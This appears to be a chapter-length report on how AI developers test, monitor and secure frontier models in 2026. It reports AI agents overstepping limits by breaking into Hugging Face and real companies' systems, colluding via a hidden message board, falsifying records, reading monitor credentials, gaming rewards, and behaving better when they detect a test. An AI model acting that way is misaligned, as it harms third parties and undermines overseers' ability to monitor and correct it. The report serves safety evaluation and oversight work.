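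The company then chooses the tasks. The least demanding approach is to compare the new model with an older one that the company already considers safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the company may not need to test further. Otherwise it can test the model for a particular skill that experts think attackers have trouble mastering. The most demanding approach is to simulate a large part of an attack. Some novices attempt harmless versions of the steps with the model's help and others without it, and testers compare how many in each group succeed.

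A task with a published answer may measure memory instead of ability, so developers look for unpublished material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

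Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They give it good instructions, suitable tools, plenty of computing power and several attempts, and they use a version that doesn't refuse. Outsiders who lack such a version can get misleading scores. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's filters blocked some test questions and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the results partly measured the wrong model. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared deal with elicitation.

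Nobody can test a model with every tool and every prompt. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore suggest asking only what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The answer may be very different for a lone criminal than for a government with classified data. This makes the task manageable, but the quality of the result depends on how well testers guess who the attacker will be.

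A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on about 61 percent of the questions it answered, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6 percent. That is strong evidence of knowledge. But OpenAI's High threshold is about novices doing practical work, and an exam result cannot show how much better a novice would do with the model than with a search engine. Measuring that directly requires a trial with novices.

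The last step is to decide whether the results call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the same biological safeguards it was already using. Because this reasoning depends on the comparison with Mythos 5.1, any mistake about that model would carry over to Opus 5.5.

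### What the tests require

The three types of test need different people and equipment, and a company that is good at one can be unprepared for another.

| Type of test | Specialists | Test environment | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Virologists, security researchers, engineers who can build agents, and people to provide a baseline | A version that doesn't refuse, in an isolated network or simulated laboratory | High when agents work for hours on each task | Short for sets of questions, much longer for trials with people |
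| Safeguards | People and AI systems skilled at getting round refusals | Versions with each layer of protection switched on and off | Rises with the number of attacks | Enough to find a gap, repair it and test again |
| Alignment | Researchers who can build believable scenarios and study the model's reasoning | Simulated tools with no route to real systems | High, because rare behavior takes thousands of runs to find | Before staff begin using the model, and again before release |

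Safeguard testing needs to leave time for repairs, as SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the separate biological filters off, the model refused only 2.1 percent of the requests about DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

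The filters blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have noticed the gap. The gap mattered because attackers can sometimes get past a filter, and developers may switch filters off for trusted customers. The schedule had room for one round of repairs. If a second serious problem had emerged on 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it or delay the release.

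### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September and revised several times that month, is a good example of the whole process. Its main capability finding was that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

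OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company tightened its internal controls, paused work that did not yet comply, and planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

The next table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the safeguard and alignment tests. Lower is better in every row.

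| What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 15 attempts to hijack the model with instructions hidden in other content | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Attempts to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
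| The same, when the model has rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehavior in simulated coding for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI created the test with the off-limits system in response to the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model has to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest of these problems and put a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol often tried to get the second flag, while Astra never did and solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately.

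For the coding test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Sol and Astra each continued the tasks from the same point, with another AI simulating the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

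OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and released it, with monitoring of all use that involves tools. The comparison is convincing because the improvement appears across many tests, several of which OpenAI built after training finished. But outside testers gave reasons to doubt that Astra is aligned enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety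 research.

These runs resemble OpenAI's test with the off-limits system, where Astra had a perfect score. In both, Astra faced hard hacking problems and had a tempting way to cheat. The different results suggest that Astra had learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden targets better than others. They could also mean that Astra recognised AISI's simulation as unreal and treated the attacks as harmless. It often considered that possibility in its written reasoning, and AISI is running more experiments to measure how much this mattered.

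### How much a clean record proves

A score of zero is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

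p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came fairly close to this with Astra. It gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels, with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The upper bound on the rate is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, so even this result doesn't establish that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough either, because a model that carries out ten million tasks a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

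Long tasks make it harder to run enough trials. If each trial takes an agent half an hour, 30,000 trials take 15,000 hours of running time. A tester who can run 20 agents at once would need a month. The tester would have to run more than 200 at once to finish in three days, the time Apollo had for all its tests of Astra.

The formula also assumes that every trial provides new information. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the model always acts the same way in a given scenario, the tester has in effect run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 percent. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials like this, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them:

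effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The tester can't measure the correlation from a clean record, because every result is the same. Writing more scenarios is safer than repeating the old ones, but it takes more of the specialists' time.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, however many trials are run. When Apollo ran its task without the explanation of harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. That is more than ten times the upper bound from the 20,000 clean runs with the same model and task. (Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, far more often than Astra.) AISI's results changed even more with the wording of the instructions.

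Outside events can also change a judgement based on tests. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It kept the higher estimate when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A blog post by the company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 39 percent on an edition of the test dated June to August 2026. The new edition leaves some room to measure improvement, but someone will have to keep making new ones. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden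 instructions because recent models had saturated them.

A saturated test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how much more capable the next model is. The low-effort comparison with an older model therefore stops working when abilities are highest.

AISI tried to solve the problem by making its testing more realistic. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used its hardest range, a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, while in the next generation GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all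 12.

Realistic tasks are also expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal's company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before running any models. A flaw also becomes much less useful as a test once its details are public, because the next model may learn them in training.

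### Models that recognise a test

Saturation mostly affects capability tests. Alignment tests can mislead for another reason, since a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Given this level of awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

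A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this by adding one line to the start of a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent, but had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

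Anthropic checks both the model's internal states and its words for awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading those internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts received a high score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does list as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

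OpenAI has some evidence that awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra showed awareness in 9.6 percent of cases and Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check relies on the models' written reasoning, so it misses any awareness that doesn't appear there.

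*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents OpenAI's summary of the November model with critical commentary. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of awareness. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. His view is reasonable, although the size of the effect is unknown.

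### Testers who run out of time

Better tests would help only if evaluators had time to run them. Some evaluators told Axios in July that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often had to share one connection with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large or thorough tests. Companies provide this access voluntarily, so evaluators have little power to demand more.

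Apollo's work on Astra partly fits this description. Apollo had three days, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It had enough capacity for tens of thousands of runs, so it mainly lacked time to study what they meant. Faster computers can't fully replace that time, because someone has to read the transcripts, notice that a scenario looks artificial, and write a better one.

The shortage gets worse as companies release models more often. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who needs a month to build new tests and a month to run them would have about two weeks left before starting again, and most evaluators test several companies' models.

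### Why testing has to begin during training

The harm in the July incident occurred during a test, which shows that testing just before release can come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, concludes that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage in training or in the company's own tests. The same reasoning applies to models that speed up AI research, because a company can use them internally long before it sells them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

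A model tested partway through training may fail because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so a low score may not mean it lacks the ability being tested. Testers can give a saved copy some extra training before they test it, which takes time and computing power, or they can lower the score that triggers an alarm and accept more false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching for early signs, such as how well the model predicts specialist scientific text, and using automated tests that take few resources to decide which training runs need closer study.

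OpenAI has moved some of its testing earlier. Since the July incident, a new model has had to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and even then its use as a coding agent is restricted at first. The company also monitors Astra models whenever they use tools, including in training and tests. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use.

Testing a model during training takes more than a team that writes a report before launch. The developer needs tests ready before training begins, computing power set aside for them, and specialists available throughout a run that may last months. Someone must also have the authority to interrupt an expensive run when a result is bad. As of December 2025, four of the twelve developer frameworks in METR's comparison included no conditions for halting development.

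Early tests can't replace later ones, because safeguards are not complete until near release and a model's abilities can grow after release without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues point to Big Sleep, a system in which Google gave a language model a code browser and other tools. The system found a previously unknown software flaw. Outsiders can build similar systems around a released model and discover abilities that its developer missed. A developer therefore has to repeat its capability tests when better tools appear, even if it hasn't trained anything new.

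Earlier testing also means running models before anyone knows what they can do, so the test environment has to be secure from the start. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

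## Monitoring models in use and protecting their weights

Testers can try a model only in the situations they think of, and customers soon use it in others. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to misuse it. Goemans and colleagues cite this case in arguing that developers should keep monitoring models after release. A developer also has to monitor the agents its own staff run. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began with such agents.

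### What a developer has to be able to see

Monitoring starts with logs of the instructions a model received, the reasoning it wrote down, the tools it used and the results they returned. An automated filter, usually another AI model or a set of rules, reads the logs and flags suspicious sessions. People review the flagged sessions, and somebody needs the power to stop the model. After an incident, the developer has to tell the people affected, report to regulators where the law requires it, and find out what went wrong.

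Some filters check a model's actions before it takes them. OpenAI, for example, offers its coding customers a mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. Other filters review transcripts hours or days later. Late review is cheaper and doesn't slow the model down, but it only finds harm after it has happened.

A single session can also look innocent when it is part of an attack spread over many accounts. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, includes a system that would investigate such attacks with little or no human involvement. The target date is 1 January 2027, and the first version would cover only cyberattacks on some of the company's products.

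Being able to stop a model matters during training too. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to score well for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier copy of the model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

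### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day. Even if its filter wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, or one every nine seconds. If a person needed five minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 833 hours a day and occupy about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Because false alarms also arrive on weekends, the developer would need to employ nearly 150 people on five-day weeks.

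| Arrangement | False alarms reaching people each day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, 1% false alarms | 100,000 | 8,333 | 1,042 |
| One filter, 0.1% false alarms | 10,000 | 833 | 104 |
| One filter, 0.01% false alarms | 1,000 | 83 | 10 |
| 0.1% filter, then a second automated stage that clears 95% of its false alarms | 500 | 42 | 5 |

The second stage greatly reduces reviewers' work, but it will also dismiss some dangerous sessions. Suppose 10 of the day's sessions are dangerous and each stage flags 90 percent of the dangerous sessions it receives. The first stage alone would send reviewers nine of the 10, along with 10,000 false alarms. Adding the second would reduce this to about eight dangerous sessions and 500 false alarms. Whether the extra missed session is acceptable depends on how much harm one session can do. The second stage also removes fewer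 false alarms if it is too similar to the first, because it will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially when nearly everything they see is harmless. In the single-filter example, a reviewer who checks 96 flags a day would see a dangerous session about once every 12 working days. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

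Five minutes is also optimistic for an agent that has worked for hours. A developer that wants to interrupt an attack can't let flags wait until the next morning. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### Why a company's own agents are harder to watch

Customers normally use a model with filters and standing instructions that discourage harmful actions, but researchers often switch these off for capability tests. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model in a hacking test tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions that customers get. OpenAI had therefore been running its most dangerous tests with much weaker protection than it gave the public.

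Internal agents also start closer to valuable assets, such as source code, credentials, other experiments and the weights themselves. They share services, so a filter that checks each session separately may miss what a group of them is doing. There are now a great many of these agents, and Anthropic says that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring.

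The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, before any of the incidents became public. Its roadmap also sets a goal of "eyes on everything" for internal AI development by January 2027. The company would keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people and models. The same records would help against a human spy, so they would be useful even to a developer that doesn't believe in misaligned AI.

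### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents sent one another messages and files. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 of these messages and files.

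Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of others on a shared internal service and turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents had joined by 13 July. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

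Within hours the agents could produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they began to study the scorer. That led some to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 already established on the board, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. As METR understands it, the check they were trying to defeat did not exist, because OpenAI's version of the test never looked at how an agent got its answer.

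The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data.

Amodei described the group as a "fanatically devoted collective". METR did find agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, sometimes under pressure from a "recruiter" agent. But it also found that the agents sometimes fell into conflict, so the group was less disciplined than Amodei's phrase suggests. The agents' stated motives, to pass the test and help their peers, are less sinister than a wish to harm people, but Hugging Face still suffered the break-in.

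### What OpenAI noticed and when

METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Started an earlier message board during training and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
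| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | Hacking tests had resumed on 7 July |
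| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response yet |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A new alarm led to an investigation; OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI had an alarm two weeks before the break-in and evidence of a serious compromise six days before it. It had the data it needed, but the people who saw the warnings didn't recognise how serious they were. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen one in May. Hugging Face found the intruders first. OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it by the time the two companies made contact.

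OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning had focused on coding agents that staff used, and much less on research runs. Responders had no company-wide tool for halting every test of a given type. It was also unclear which model behavior counted as an incident, which teams had to be told, and who could decide to pause the work.

Training had made the problem worse. In some runs, agents that probed forbidden parts of their environment had still been rewarded for finishing the task. OpenAI found that this probing increased during one of the runs, though a reviewer who looked only at test scores would have seen an improving model.

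OpenAI's new rules deal with most of these gaps. Besides extending its reasoning monitors to training and tests, the company aims to notify staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The pause rule is probably the most important change, because it treats an unexplained alarm as a reason to stop, which reverses the assumption behind the decision of 27 June.

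### How far a developer can trust its monitors

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's evidence makes this plausible. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify records of their actions.

That openness may not last. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of training, which is difficult in practice. Anthropic discovered that software errors had included the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

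The falsified records are a more immediate problem. METR found clear signs of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it studied. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both findings may be true, because a log can accurately record a false result, but that result could still fool a reviewer. All the falsifications METR found were small trials, and it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Monitoring is also dependable only if the agents being monitored can't reach it, and Axios reports that on 19 July agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

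Investigators also need good records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether models colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The team still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it called often unreliable, and it could not run the main model itself. OpenAI twice invited METR back, and the more complete data it received led it to expand and revise its conclusions.

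### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

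The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. It had considered early on that this might be the real internet, but persuaded itself otherwise.
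- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, and no model had to break out of containment. Anthropic first called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it said they also reflected two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's later description fits the evidence better, because a misconfigured network doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

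The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had Anthropic until it searched for them in late July. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If six runs are bad and a company checks a random 10 percent of all runs, it has a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9^6) of checking at least one bad run. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would have to check 39 percent of all runs, and its filter would still have to flag the bad run.

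Anthropic now runs a filter that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to monitor the models in real time and to confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. While building these protections, it paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, riskier kinds of training. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) points out that Anthropic had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The pauses were part of what it took to add monitoring after the models had outgrown the old arrangements.

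### Why stolen weights undo other safeguards

Filters, logs, account bans and emergency stops depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't recall the copy, just as it couldn't recall an open-weight model, and may not know who has it.

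The research organisation RAND (2024) found that a thief who had a model's weights would need only the computing power to run it, which costs very little compared with training, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND also counted at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a leading model had already leaked and could not be recovered.

Unauthorised access to a model is much less serious than theft of its weights. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, and kept using it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating. The company could still close the accounts and study what the group had done, which would have been impossible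 if the group had taken the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive access; outside security reviews |
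| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights; an insider-threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models serving customers; eight independent layers |

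In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It thought developing the necessary measures might take about five years and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens.

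Another dispute was about limiting how fast data can leave. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a slow enough connection would make theft impractical. Suppose the weights occupy 2 terabytes, and the model's 10 million daily sessions each produce 10,000 tokens of about 4 bytes, or 400 gigabytes a day in total. A single limit for the whole company would have to allow at least that much, and a thief who could use all of it would have the weights in five days. But if 10,000 servers share the work equally, each would send only 40 megabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one server capped at that rate would need about 137 years. Limits on individual servers look very effective where the servers only answer customers. They are much harder to apply to research and training, where staff regularly move large files, which may be why some of RAND's experts expected severe harm to legitimate work.

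RAND designed the levels with human attackers in mind. A capable model running inside the company's network is more like an insider who can find unknown software flaws, and many copies of it can work at once. Anthropic now lists both weight theft and its own models breaking out of its systems as security risks. A company that postpones defenses against insiders, as RAND's SL2 does, is therefore badly prepared for its own agents.

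### What companies claim to meet

Anthropic applies ASL-3, its own standard covering both misuse and security, to its most powerful models. The roadmap doesn't give an equivalent RAND level. The company hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't guarantee how well the measures will work against future attackers. Protection against "most attackers" is compatible with RAND's SL3 but falls well short of a claim to stop a determined state, although Amodei's June proposal for legislation lists well-resourced state actors as a threat to weights.

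In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker said no company had stated this publicly, so the estimate is one specialist's guess.

Recent changes at Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how much work remains. Since April, Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. RAND recommended similar steps in 2024, describing them as urgent and mostly achievable within a year. OpenAI moved the weights of the research models involved in the July incident to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It had reported that every model in that family was shut down by 23 July, but six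 days later it found another saved version still running. Following RAND's advice to keep all copies in a few controlled places would make such an oversight less likely.

SL5 remains a research project. A first version of the detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security.

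Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to this know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique could save a rival years of work. A technique can be explained in a conversation, so limits on data transfer don't help. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it, and the higher levels also restrict researchers' travel and communication. This conflicts with the openness that helps colleagues notice a problem, such as a message board that one team has seen and another hasn't heard of.

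Anthropic has made security work one of the conditions for starting its postponed pretraining run. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met that condition, because the public version of its roadmap omits details that could help an attacker. Anthropic shares the full version with its employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

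## Internal governance and outside auditing

When a developer sets its own conditions, as Anthropic has for its January pretraining run, it also judges whether it has met them. Outsiders therefore need some reason to trust the process. They can ask whether anyone inside the company has the power to refuse, and whether anyone independent can see what the insiders saw.

### Who inside a company can say no

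An executive or a committee has to decide whether to start a training run, let staff use a model, or release it. Everyone has to know who makes each decision and what evidence the decision-maker must see first. OpenAI lacked this in July, when its staff weren't sure who could pause the hacking tests.

The decision-maker relies on a risk function, meaning staff who run or review the safety tests and whose pay and promotion don't depend on a launch. If they report to the head of product, he or she can keep sending them back to review the tests until they give a more favorable answer. Staff who are separate from the product team can withhold approval, and only the decision-maker can go ahead without it.

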